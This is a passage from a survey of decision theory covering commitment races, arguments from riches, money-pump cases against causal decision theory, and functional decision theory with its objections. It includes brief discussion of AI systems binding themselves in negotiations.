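Blackmailers can bind themselves too. In the computer virus case, the researcher releases a program that will automatically crash the market unless he is paid. If the target has already bound itself to refuse and the researcher doesn't know, both lose at least $150 million. Each side therefore wants to bind itself first and make sure the other knows, just as a driver in a game of chicken might throw her steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it.

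Suppose that both drivers get 0 if they both swerve and −10 if they crash. If only one swerves, she gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither can bind herself, each goes straight with probability 0.1 at the mixed equilibrium, which is worth −0.1 to each. Now let both drivers decide, before the game and without seeing the other's decision, whether to throw out the wheel. A driver who still has a wheel will swerve if the other has thrown hers out. The payoffs to one driver are:

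| | The other binds herself | The other stays unbound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bind oneself to go straight | −10 | 1 |
| Stay unbound | −1 | −0.1 |

If b is her credence that the other driver will bind herself, then:

U(bind) = (1 − b) × 1 + b × (−10) = 1 − 11b

U(stay unbound) = (1 − b) × (−0.1) + b × (−1) = −0.1 − 0.9b

Binding has the higher U only if b is below 1.1/10.1, or about 10.9%. If both drivers bind themselves with this probability, neither can gain by changing, and the game is worth about −0.2 to each. The chance of a crash is about 2%, compared with 1% when neither could bind herself. An even earlier opportunity to bind lowers the value to about −0.29. Each driver would like to be able to bind herself, but both are worse off when both can.

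Against a twin, a driver's own decision is evidence about b, so the choice is unstable for a causal decision theorist. If she starts with b at 5%, U is 0.45 for binding and about −0.15 for staying unbound. Plain causal decision theory allows her to act on those values at once, and if her twin does the same, they will crash. If she keeps deliberating, she becomes more confident that her twin will bind as she leans toward binding herself, until b reaches 10.9% and U is the same for both options. Even then, the twins may break the tie in the same way. If they always did, both would bind 10.9% of the time, and each would lose about 1.2 on average.

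An evidential decision theorist would leave the wheel in place. If the twins choose alike 99% of the time, V is −9.89 for binding and about −0.11 for staying unbound. Staying unbound has the higher V whenever the chance that they choose alike is above 2/11.9, or about 17%. This helps only against someone whose choice is correlated with hers. Against a stranger, V equals U, and she too should bind herself if b is below 10.9%.

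In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that agents who care only about the consequences of their acts can get caught in a commitment race. He calls them both bullies and cowards because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will give in to any credible threat unless their reputation matters enough. Each therefore has a reason to bind itself before it learns what the other has done.

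Being "first" in such a race depends on what the agents know about each other, not on the clock. Suppose one driver always checks whether the other still has his steering wheel before deciding what to do. If his decision were independent of this habit, checking would be a good idea, because she would never bind herself into a crash. But if he knows that she checks and will yield if his wheel is gone, he can safely throw it out. Learning more before binding can therefore make an agent easier to exploit. Kokotajlo worries that the pressure to bind early will lead agents to do so before they have thought it through.

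His main concern is with advanced AI systems, which might be able to bind themselves by altering their own code. He imagines two systems that each resolve to punish bullies, but use different formulas for a fair division and so disagree about which demands count as bullying. When they meet years later, they are locked into a war that neither wanted. He responds to the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people by saying that software may make credible threats more easily and may care less about its reputation. He isn't certain that the problem is big.

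In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that an agent could resist this pressure by choosing its terms before it simulates the other side. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and fell back on the weaker claim that, if both sides race, the proposal could still keep a slight overlap in their demands from escalating into disaster.

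## Whether losing money shows that the theory assumes too little

A causal decision theorist who can't bind herself in time pays blackmailers, dies in Parfit's desert and leaves Newcomb's problem with only $1,000. Many critics conclude that something is missing from her theory. One-boxers used to taunt two-boxers by asking, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", and philosophers still use the taunt as the argument's name. Ahmed and Price (2012), in *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'*, set it out in steps that run roughly as follows:

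1. One-boxers leave Newcomb's problem with more money, on average, than two-boxers.
2. Anyone who understands the problem can see this.
3. One-boxing therefore foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. Causal decision theory therefore recommends the act that foreseeably does worse.
5. So it is rational to take one box.

Causal decision theorists reject the move from step 4 to step 5, which assumes that an act is rational if the people who choose it have a higher average return. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, points out that this assumption begs the question. With a 90% reliable predictor, the average return is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. These averages are the V's of the two acts, so the assumption amounts to assuming that rational agents maximize V.

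Wells thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. One-boxers end up richer, and the simplest explanation seems to be that they choose more sensibly, so a causal decision theorist needs a better one.

### Unequal opportunities

Wells describes a problem called Bluecomb, in which the agent who chooses worse usually ends up richer. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but the opaque box contains $1,000,000 only if a reliable observer judged yesterday that the agent has blue eyes. Suppose a blue-eyed agent takes one box every month and a green-eyed agent takes both. The blue-eyed agent usually makes $1,000,000 and the green-eyed agent usually makes $1,000. But the blue-eyed agent chooses badly, because she leaves $1,000 behind each time. She is richer only because the observer gave her better opportunities.

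Suppose that Newcomb's predictor uses a brain scan to look for a property that one-boxers tend to have. One-boxers are then richer because they usually find a full box. Two-boxers usually find an empty one, so they get $1,000, which is the most they can get.

The parallel between Bluecomb and Newcomb's problem isn't exact. An evidential decision theorist would also take both boxes in Bluecomb, because she already knows her eye color and her choice gives her no further evidence about the observer's judgment. In Newcomb's problem, her choice is evidence of what the scan found. The causal decision theorist answers that this evidence doesn't give anyone a new opportunity, since choosing one box today can't change yesterday's scan.

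Ahmed attacks this reply in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, using examples named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In these examples, someone makes a choice on her own, while a bystander stands ready to make her choose the same way if she shows signs of doing otherwise. Many philosophers say she had no opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who agrees with them can't also say that two-boxers never had an opportunity to get rich. People who think she did have the opportunity can still give the reply.

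*Newcomb University* (Elga 2020) is a short play that makes each side look foolish in turn. In it, a professor of causal decision theory keeps sticking his finger into special electrical outlets that have already scanned his brain. If an outlet predicted that he would touch it, it shocks him if he does and gives him a slightly worse shock from a distance if he doesn't. If it predicted that he wouldn't, it never shocks him, but plays a pleasant melody if he touches it. Touching is better in both cases, so he touches the outlets and gets shocked. Passing children, cats and freshmen leave the outlets alone and don't get shocked.

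In the next scene, a professor of evidential decision theory prepares to give a visitor a painful shock for the visitor's own good. If a reliable device predicted last week that the professor would do this, it left the visitor alone. Otherwise it gave the visitor 20 shocks. Shocking the visitor today therefore indicates a total of one shock, while not doing so indicates 20. The visitor remembers what happened last week and offers to tell her, but the professor covers her ears because either answer would convince her that a shock today was pointless.

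The visitor thinks both professors are mad, but the two problems have the same structure, so anyone who thinks people should leave the outlets alone should also think the visitor should get the shock. Elga suspects that the details of at least one of the stories mislead us. For instance, we may still half-believe that the outlets are ordinary, and touching ordinary outlets would be foolish on either theory. He concludes that each side has to defend its own answer and explain why the opposing intuition is tempting. The causal decision theorist can at least say that every outcome available to the first professor involved a shock, and that he chose the milder shock.

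However, poverty is sometimes a sign of bad choices. Wells describes a box that holds either a check for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000, depending on the toss of a fair coin. The agent can take it for free or pay $3,000 for it. People who take it for free gain an average of $1,000, and people who pay lose an average of $2,000. Everyone has the same opportunities, so the difference must come from how they choose. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow imagines a two-boxer who draws a similar distinction. For this two-boxer, the sign of rationality is the wealth that agents *create* in the long run, not the wealth they end up with.

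### Cases where evidential decision theory does worse

If it is fair to compare average returns, an evidential decision theorist should worry about problems in which she ends up poorer than a causal decision theorist. Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, concluded that nobody could create such a problem simply by reversing Newcomb's. If a predictor convincingly announces that he has rewarded people who choose a certain act, choosing it becomes evidence of the reward, and the act's V goes up.

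Arntzenius tried to get around this with bets on baseball. The Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. An agent can risk $2 to win $1 on the Yankees, or risk $1 to win $2 on the Red Sox. Before she bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win her bet. Whatever he says, V is higher for betting on the Red Sox, since that bet has the larger win and the smaller loss. An agent who always bets on the Red Sox loses an average of 70 cents a game, while one who always bets on the Yankees gains 70 cents.

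Ahmed and Price objected to the case, and Wells agrees that it fails. A causal decision theorist can't count on always backing the Yankees. If she has just heard that she will lose her bet, and she expects to bet on the Yankees, she must conclude that the Red Sox will win, so she would rather bet on them. Among people who have heard the same prediction, those who bet on the Red Sox do better.

Wells's own case adds a light to the box with the check or the invoice. A predictor has forecast whether the agent will buy the box or take it for free, and has set the light as follows:

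| | Forecast: takes it for free | Forecast: buys it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The box holds the check | Light on | Coin toss decides |
| The box holds the invoice | Coin toss decides | Light off |

The agent can look at the light before choosing, at no cost, or pay $2,000 to choose without seeing it. Suppose the predictor is perfect. If the light is on and the agent buys the box, the box must hold the check. If the light is on and the agent takes it for free, the chance of the check is two thirds. So when the light is on:

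V(buy) = $3,000

V(take for free) = 2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000 ≈ $2,667

When the light is off, the chance of the check is one third for an agent who buys and zero for one who doesn't:

V(buy) = 1/3 × $3,000 − 2/3 × $7,000 ≈ −$3,667

V(take for free) = −$4,000

An evidential decision theorist who looks will therefore buy the box, whatever the light shows. But before she looks, buying has a V of −$2,000 and taking the box for free has a V of $1,000, so she hopes that she won't buy it. She pays the $2,000 to avoid seeing the light, takes the box for free and loses an average of $1,000. A causal decision theorist looks, sees that taking the box for free saves $3,000 whatever it holds, and gains an average of $1,000. The predictor can't be to blame, because a fair coin decides what is in the box. (It does have to be very good. At these prices, an evidential decision theorist will buy after looking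 only if the forecasts are more than about 97% reliable.)

The argument works only if each agent expects to follow its own theory at the second stage and neither can commit itself at the first stage to a later choice. If the evidential decision theorist could commit herself to look and then take the box for free, she would do so and earn as much as the causal decision theorist. Wells replies that causal decision theorists can't commit themselves either and still do better, so the inability to commit can't explain the difference.

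Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, argues that Wells's story could describe four different decision problems, and that evidential decision theorists do at least as well in all of them. He objects partly that the two agents start with different evidence, because each knows which theory it will use later. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, replies that the agents in Newcomb's problem also start with different evidence, since the one-boxer expects a full box and the two-boxer an empty one. If this difference makes Wells's comparison unfair, it makes the original argument from Newcomb's problem unfair too.

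Weatherson also has a case that avoids the complaint. A chooser sees how a fair coin has landed and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon, who hasn't seen the coin, hears the announcement and guesses how it landed. The chooser's payoffs are:

| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads, chooser says Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, chooser says Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, chooser says Up | 40 | 28 |
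| Tails, chooser says Down | 0 | 44 |

Before the game, the demon has made a nearly perfect forecast of what the chooser would say in each case. If the announcement tells him nothing about the coin, or isn't what he forecast, he guesses at random. On heads, everyone says Up. On tails, the average payoffs are:

| | Forecast: Up on tails | Forecast: Down on tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Say Up | 34 | 40 |
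| Say Down | 22 | 44 |

An evidential decision theorist compares 34 with 44 and says Down. She gets 40 on heads and 44 on tails, for an average of 42. On Gallow's graded rule, Up scores 34 − 22 = 12 and Down scores 44 − 40 = 4, so a chooser who follows it says Up. Since he says Up on heads too, the demon has to guess at random, and the chooser's average is (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127. All choosers who see tails have the same beliefs about what they would have done on heads, so Ahmed's complaint about differing evidence doesn't apply.

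Not all other causal theories succeed here. Under plain causal decision theory, the chooser says Up on tails only if he is more than 25% confident that the demon predicted he would. Both announcements are stable, so a theory that requires equilibrium allows either. Arntzenius thinks the agent should be in the best equilibrium, so on his view the chooser would say Down and average 42.

Weatherson doesn't think his case refutes evidential decision theory. If the payoff of 400 is replaced with any positive x, nobody changes what they say, but the average for people who always say Up becomes (108 + x)/4, which is below 42 if x is less than 60. So which theory makes more money depends on x, although a chooser can win x only if the coin lands heads, when the theories agree. He concludes that evidential decision theorists can't consistently use the argument from riches. In *Richness and rationality*,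 Bales (2018) also argues that this argument doesn't settle the dispute over causal decision theory.

### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

The opportunity reply is harder to use when an agent could have walked away without losing anything. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a seller who offers two boxes for $1 each. The buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would *not* buy, and both of them think her predictions are 75% accurate. Whichever box he buys, it has a 25% chance of holding the money:

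V(buy a box) = 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

V(buy nothing) = $0

A causal decision theorist uses his present credences about what the boxes hold. At least one box contains money, and both do if the seller expected him to buy nothing. His credences that each box is full therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of those credences is 0.5 or more. Buying that box has a U of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so he buys it. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

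The seller can profit even if her predictions are much less accurate than this. If she is right 51% of the time, she can put $2.03 in the boxes instead of $3, and the buyer will still buy and lose a little on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that people are this predictable even when it puts them at a disadvantage. By October 2020, an online rock-paper-scissors program had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost.

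Neither unadorned causal decision theory nor a requirement of equilibrium protects the buyer from losing money. In equilibrium he divides his credence equally between buying one box and buying the other, and U is $0.50 for either. If the seller can't foresee how he will break the tie, he gains $0.50 on average, but if she can foresee it 75% of the time, he loses $0.25 on average.

The graded rule also fails, for the same reason it rejected the envelope when the Frustrater had more money to give away. If the buyer buys a box, buying nothing would have been $0.25 better. If he buys nothing, each box is at least 75% likely to hold $3, so buying one would have been at least $1.25 better. He would regret buying a box less than buying nothing, so he buys one. Under Weirich's rule he keeps his money, but only because the rule allows all three acts and then picks the one with the highest V.

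Tossing a coin would help the buyer if the seller couldn't predict the result, but she could leave both boxes empty for anyone she expects to toss one. No act is then ratifiable, because someone who knows he will toss the coin would rather not buy at all. Oesterheld and Conitzer find the imprecise credences that Borchert used to defend the envelope more promising. If the buyer judges each box by whichever of his credences makes it look worst, he buys neither, and he can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

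They also turn the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and holds the sale on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. He knows that he will otherwise buy a box on Tuesday, and on Monday he regards that purchase as something that will happen to him and lose him $0.25 on average. So he pays the $0.20, although he could have kept it by refusing both offers.

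A causal decision theorist can defend the purchase itself by pointing out that people who buy nothing usually pass up an even better opportunity than the buyer had, since they leave behind two boxes that each hold $3 and cost $1. This defense is harder to make for paying the $0.20. The buyer can't do better by changing Monday's choice alone, because he expects to buy on Tuesday, but he would certainly do better by refusing both times.

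Like Wells's case, this loss requires that the buyer know on Monday what he will do on Tuesday and be unable to bind himself. Anyone who uses Wells's case against evidential decision theory therefore can't dismiss this one by saying that the buyer only lacks a way to bind himself. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that when a causal decision theorist changes her mind in Newcomb's problem, she can point to the moment she lost her influence over the forecast. Nothing like that happens between Monday and Tuesday. The buyer's view changes only because he evaluates a present act differently from a future one.

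### Turning down a free $1,000

Ahmed uses this difference more directly in *Frustration and Delay*. One of two boxes, A and B, holds $1 million. The agent can take either box now, or take $1,000 now and choose a box in five minutes. The experimenters have already used a brain scan to predict which box the agent will end up with, now or later, and put the million in the other one. Taking the $1,000 has no effect on where the million is or which box the agent ends up with, and isn't evidence about either, so it seems obvious that the agent should take it.

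Suppose the scan is 99% accurate. An agent who takes the $1,000 will probably still choose the empty box, so:

U(take the $1,000 and choose later) = $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000

U(take A now) + U(take B now) = $1,000,000

At least one box therefore has a U of $500,000 or more, and the agent turns down the $1,000. This happens whenever the scan is more than 50.1% accurate. An evidential decision theorist accepts the $1,000, because V is $11,000 for taking it and $10,000 for taking either box now.

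One objection is that if B looks better than A now, the agent should prefer taking the $1,000 and then taking B. Ahmed replies that this isn't one of the present options, because the agent can decide now to put off the choice but can't decide now how it will choose later. The agent evaluates taking B now by using its credence about where the million is, but it evaluates choosing in five minutes by predicting its own behavior, and it expects that it will probably pick the empty box.

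Ahmed shows that neither Armendt's unadorned theory nor Joyce's equilibrium requirement avoids the result. Taking the money never has the highest U, so in equilibrium the agent is certain that it won't take the money. The graded rule doesn't help an agent that is evenly divided about where the million is. If the agent takes A now, taking the money would have been $1,000 better, but if it takes the money, taking A now would have been $489,000 better. An agent that follows Weirich's rule does take the $1,000, again because the rule uses V to choose among the remaining acts.

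In Dicing with Death, a traveler can pay for a coin toss that Death can't foresee. Joyce replies that a traveler who thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city already gives himself an even chance of surviving, so he has no reason to pay for the toss. But this reasoning seems to support taking the $1,000. In five minutes the agent will have the same two boxes and the same credences about them, so by Joyce's standard it gives up nothing by waiting.

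A causal decision theorist could say that she reasonably distrusts her later self, who will probably choose the empty box. But the scan predicts her present choice just as well, and she ignores that when she evaluates her present options. Ahmed's case also needs weaker premises than the sale of boxes, because the agent doesn't have to know which decision theory she will use later. The scan already determines how likely she is to pick each box. The causal decision theorist in this case also gives up a free $1,000 that makes no difference to whether she gets the million, which is what two-boxers have always said one-boxers do.

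### Judging theories by their success

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, thinks philosophers should test decision theories the way pharmacists test drugs. An experimenter changes one thing, holds fixed whatever it doesn't influence, and compares the results. In Newcomb's problem, the result depends on what the experimenter changes. If she changes the act and holds the contents of the box fixed, two-boxing always earns $1,000 more. If she changes the decision theory an agent uses before the predictor examines it, agents whose theory recommends one-boxing earn far more.

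Greene favors testing theories by how well their users do, because he finds it odd that being rational should leave someone worse off than others with the same abilities, beliefs and luck. For the test to be fair, the agents need accurate beliefs and unlimited ability to calculate, and the rewards can't depend directly on which theory they use. A demon who kills everyone who uses causal decision theory is therefore no evidence against the theory. Newcomb's predictor meets the condition on rewards, because he rewards anyone he expects to take one box, whatever their reasons.

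Evidential decision theory does well in Newcomb's problem, but Greene finds that its success does not generalize. When both boxes are transparent, evidential and causal decision theorists alike take both. The predictor foresees this, so they usually get $1,000. Someone who would take one box even after seeing the million usually gets the million. Wells calculates that an evidential decision theorist facing a 90% reliable predictor would pay up to $799,000 not to look inside the opaque box. She would still be richer on average than a causal decision theorist, but poorer than someone who looked and took one box anyway.

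A theory can fail Greene's test by recommending an act that is good news. In the imaginary world where a lesion rather than smoking causes cancer, changing an agent's decision theory doesn't affect whether it has the lesion, so an agent whose theory recommends not smoking only misses out on some pleasure. A successful theory therefore has to recommend both smoking and one-boxing.

No existing theory fully satisfies Greene. Gauthier originally proposed that an agent follow the plan that was best at some earlier time, but he doesn't say which time. McClennen's resolute chooser needs to have made a plan, so she takes both boxes if she first hears about the predictor after the forecast. Meacham tells the agent to follow the strategy it would have chosen before it had any evidence. But an agent without evidence doesn't know whether the forecast has happened yet, and its best strategy depends on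 that. Greene suggests that functional decision theory might solve this problem.

A causal decision theorist can accept all of Greene's results and still deny that they show how she should act. Lewis and Parfit already agreed that someone could benefit from acquiring a disposition that it would be irrational to act on, and the same may be true of a decision theory. Greene needs the further claim that an act is rational *because* a successful theory recommends it, and an experiment can't establish that.

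His test also has an odd consequence in Weatherson's game with the coin. If x is 400, the most successful theory recommends saying Up on tails, and if x is 50, it recommends saying Down. An agent who has just seen tails therefore has to check the size of a prize that it can no longer win. Weatherson thinks this should trouble anyone who judges a choice by the outcomes it can still have, but he leaves open whether it counts against other theories.

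## Choosing policies instead of acts

An agent that has seen the coin land tails and still considers how large the prize for heads was is judging a whole policy, not just the act in front of it. Functional decision theory makes this a rule for choosing. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted one formula by which an agent would take one box in Newcomb's problem, pay the driver in Parfit's desert and refuse blackmail, without having to commit itself beforehand. A causal decision theorist who accepts it has to change her view of what her options are, which none of the other additions requires.

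### Setting the output of a procedure

Suppose two people on opposite sides of the world each type 6,288 + 1,048 into a calculator, and both calculators show 7,336. Neither calculator influences the other, but they work out the same sum, so if its answer were different, both displays would be different. Yudkowsky and Soares say that both displays *subjunctively depend* on the sum. If both calculators are also pink, their matching color is only a coincidence, because painting one green would leave the other pink.

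They think of a decision procedure as a function too. It takes in the agent's beliefs, values and observations, and its output is an act. An exact twin runs the same function in another body. A predictor with an accurate model of the agent runs it, or something close to it, to make the forecast. The agent should therefore choose as follows:

1. Take the causal graph and add a node for the output of the agent's procedure, given its present inputs.
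2. Draw arrows from this node to everything that depends on it: the agent's own act, the acts of any copies, and the forecasts of anyone who has modeled the procedure accurately.
3. Set the node to act A and work out what changes downstream, leaving everything else as it was.
4. Average the values of the possible outcomes, and repeat for the other available acts.
5. Do the act with the highest average.

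In symbols:

F(A) = Σ P(O given do(the procedure outputs A)) × v(O)

Soares and Levinstein reduce this to a slogan: "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action."

In Newcomb's problem, setting the node to "one box" gives the million a probability of 0.99, so F is $990,000. Setting it to "both boxes" lowers the probability to 0.01 and F to $11,000. The agent thinks that its choice and the forecast are two results of one calculation, not that its choice sends a signal into the past. It doesn't change its mind when it realizes that it will take one box and that the million is almost certainly there. Imagining that it takes both boxes means imagining that its procedure gives a different output, and the predictor would then probably have left the box empty.

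The table uses the figures from earlier sections. In both blackmail cases, the agent chooses after the letter has arrived.

| Problem | Highest U | Highest V | Highest F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | One box | One box ($990,000, against $11,000) |
| Prisoner's dilemma with an exact twin | Take the thousand | Leave it | Leave it ($1,000,000, against $1,000) |
| Death in Damascus | Depends on what the man expects to do | Stay | Stay (10, against 0) |
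| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse (−$10,000, against −$10,990) |
| Blackmail by a forecaster | Pay | Pay | Refuse (−$100, against −$990) |

F and V have the same values in the first three problems but differ in XOR blackmail. The homeowner's procedure affects whether she gets a letter, but no arrow runs from it to the termites. Setting the output to "pay" therefore leaves the chance of termites at 1% and adds a 99% chance of losing $1,000 to the blackmailer.

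The man's credence that he will ride to Aleppo doesn't appear in F, so Death in Damascus has a stable answer. He doesn't need to find an equilibrium or a ratifiable act, or to compare regrets. In Dicing with Death, he would also pay the small fee for a coin toss that Death can't foresee.

Soares and Levinstein add a third destination, which shows how much of causal reasoning the theory gives up. A woman can go to Damascus or Aleppo, or climb Mount Olympus, and Death predicts her choice perfectly. If he finds her on Olympus, she gets to talk to the gods, which makes up for the climb and for dying.

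| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Both cities dominate Olympus, so a friend who knew where Death was going would never advise her to climb. But F is 500 for climbing and 0 for either city. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that dominance can't settle the choice, because whether one act dominates another depends on how one imagines the alternatives. They say that imagining a different act with the same forecast is like imagining that a working calculator shows 3,159 when the sum still comes to 7,336.

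### Seeing the money first

In the last row of the table, the agent refuses to pay although it already has the letter. A version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes illustrates the reasoning. The predictor, who is 99% accurate, put the million in the second box only if she expected the agent to leave the thousand behind on seeing both boxes full. Once the agent sees the million, U and V are both $1,001,000 for taking both boxes and $1,000,000 for taking only the second.

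F gives a different answer because the agent doesn't use what it sees to rule out the possibility that the box is empty. The observation only tells it which part of its policy applies. The four possible policies have these average payoffs:

| If the million is there | If the million is missing | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take one box | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one box | Take one box | $990,000 |
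| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one box | $10,010 |

A functional decision theorist therefore leaves the thousand even when she can see the million. Parfit's hitchhiker is in the same position once he reaches the city, with the rescue in place of the million. Wei Dai proposed this way of choosing in 2009, under the name *updateless* decision theory. Soares and Levinstein describe their theory as a generalization of his. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate F for single acts to keep their presentation simple, but they prefer a version that chooses whole policies. As far as they can tell, the difference matters only when several agents are choosing.

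Functional decision theory makes two changes to causal decision theory. It evaluates policies from a standpoint before the evidence came in, and it lets forecasts vary with the agent's output. An evidential decision theorist could make the first change without the second. If she calculated V for whole policies, she would take one box here and refuse both blackmailers, with the same averages as in the tables. She would still disagree with a functional decision theorist about whether to smoke when a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. In the usual version of the case, smoking is evidence of the lesion, so she would refrain. A functional decision theorist would smoke, because the lesion doesn't model anybody's procedure and F is therefore higher for smoking.

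A causal decision theorist gains much less from the first change alone. Once the predictor has filled the boxes, no policy can affect their contents, so she takes both boxes even if she compares whole policies. She can also do worse than someone who chooses one act at a time. The plan with the highest U earns her $7 instead of $10 in the case of the two doors from Schwarz's *A plan you shouldn't follow (even if you think you will)*. A functional decision theorist gets the $10, because setting the output to "black box" also means that the psychologist put the money there.

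Yudkowsky and Soares offer several arguments for leaving the visible thousand behind. Causal and evidential decision theorists would both bind themselves to do so if they had enough notice, and it seems odd for the right act to depend on notice. A functional decision theorist also never pays to avoid information, whereas Wells's evidential chooser would. Finally, a causal decision theorist who could rewrite her decision procedure would stop using causal decision theory for future forecasts, but functional decision theory seems to recommend its own continued use. Joyce and some other causal decision theorists accept that a rational agent may want to change its procedure but don't consider this a defect.

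F favors refusing blackmail only when the blackmailer's forecasts are accurate enough to make refusing the better policy. Against such a blackmailer, Yudkowsky and Soares would have the agent refuse even when it knows that the letter it received was a mistake.

### A bomb in plain view

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) describes a case where this reasoning has a much worse result. A woman must take one of two open boxes. The left box is free but contains a bomb that will certainly burn her to death if she takes it. The right box is empty and costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated her and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note saying that the bomb is in the left box because she expected the woman to take the right one.

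U and V are both higher for paying the $100. But if the woman's procedure is set to "left", the predictor almost certainly foresaw this and planted no bomb, so F is higher for the left box unless burning to death is worse than losing about 100 trillion trillion dollars. MacAskill objects that an agent that knows exactly what each act will lead to should choose the best result. The woman also has no reputation to protect, because she is the last person in the universe and will never meet another predictor.

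A defender can reply that this is the rare bad outcome of a good policy. Nearly everyone who would take the left box finds it safe and saves $100. This explains why someone might want to have been such a person. But to show that the woman should take the bomb, the defender must also claim that she should give weight to possibilities she knows are false.

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, makes the same objection with ordinary blackmail. Schwarz argues that someone who can escape ruin with a single payment of $1 should obviously pay. It is irrelevant that the blackmailer would probably not have threatened them if they were the kind of person who refuses, because the blackmailer has already made the threat. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

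In another of his cases, the functional agent's life goes badly. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable, though he would much rather live miserably than not exist. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist, so F is higher for having them. A comment on *A reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* accepts this verdict. But the man already exists and would stay alive if he had no children.

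### If a function had a different output

In step 3, the agent supposes that its procedure outputs A. If it actually outputs B on those inputs, this supposition is mathematically impossible, like supposing that 6,288 + 1,048 isn't 7,336. Philosophers call a conditional that starts from an impossible supposition a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of counterpossibles, and they call this the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory. They find it encouraging that mathematicians can reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though that may turn out to be impossible.

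The agent also needs to know where to draw the arrows in its graph. Pearl showed how to work out causal structure from observation and experiment, but nobody has shown how to work out what depends on a function. Yudkowsky and Soares think this may be the largest open problem for their theory.

Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a philosophy journal, raises three difficulties. First, when mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. An agent that reasoned this way would conclude that if its procedure recommended two-boxing, the box would be both empty and full. Second, the agent would presumably remain certain of basic arithmetic, which entails that the supposition is false, so its credences would break the laws of probability. Third, the function covers every decision the agent might face, so the agent needs to know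 whether a different output for this problem would mean different outputs for others. If it would, the agent might choose an act here because of the advantages of some other act elsewhere.

Kocurek is a causal decision theorist, but he thinks this part of functional decision theory can be repaired. *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* distinguishes two meanings of "the agent's decision procedure": the function the agent actually uses, and whatever function it would be using in the imagined situation. On the first reading, the agent has to suppose something impossible. On the second, it only supposes that it was a different sort of chooser, which could have been true. The predictor would then have studied that chooser and made a different forecast. Kocurek thinks the second reading is arguably enough to recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem, smoking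 in the lesion case and staying in Damascus.

This reading also suits people better, since few of us know exactly how we make decisions. The choice of reading matters unless an agent is certain which function it uses and would remain certain whatever output it imagined. Such certainty is rare among humans but may be reasonable for a program that can read its own source code.

Twins are more difficult because if one had been a different sort of chooser, the other need not have been, unless whatever changed the first would also have changed the second. Two strangers whose procedures happened to be identical would therefore have no reason to cooperate. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares want to include such cases. They say that if humans and aliens built calculators independently, the displays would still depend on the same sum.

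For agents that do know their own function, Kocurek answers the worry about probability by separating the theorist's logic from the agent's. The theorist states the laws of probability in ordinary logic. When the agent supposes that a false sum is true, it considers an interpretation of the symbols on which the sentence is true. Its credences about the reinterpreted sentences can still obey those laws. Kocurek grants that the agent needs to know which reinterpretations are reasonable, and that this depends on the context. His proposal makes the calculation coherent, but the agent still lacks a general method for finding the arrows.

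### When two processes run the same function

To draw the arrows, the agent also has to know which parts of the world are running its procedure. MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about this. He imagines a foreign calculator that prints a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one wouldn't. If the sign means "positive" in that country, the two calculators compute the same function in different notation, but if it means "negative", they compute different functions. Since the physical process is the same in both cases, MacAskill concludes that which function the foreign calculator computes depends on how we interpret it. With a loose enough interpretation, part of the American economy might count as running the agent's procedure, and the agent would have to imagine the economy changing with its choice.

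His other examples concern predictors that don't run anything like the agent's procedure. In one, Scottish people tend to take one box and English people tend to take both, and the predictor knows only where the agent comes from. The agent's choice is then only correlated with the prediction, so a functional decision theorist should take both boxes. But one-boxers still leave richer on average, and leaving richer was supposed to be a reason for adopting the theory. We can also imagine a series of predictors, each slightly more sophisticated than the last, from a simple physical process to a full simulation. At some point a tiny change in the predictor would switch the theory's recommendation from two boxes to one.

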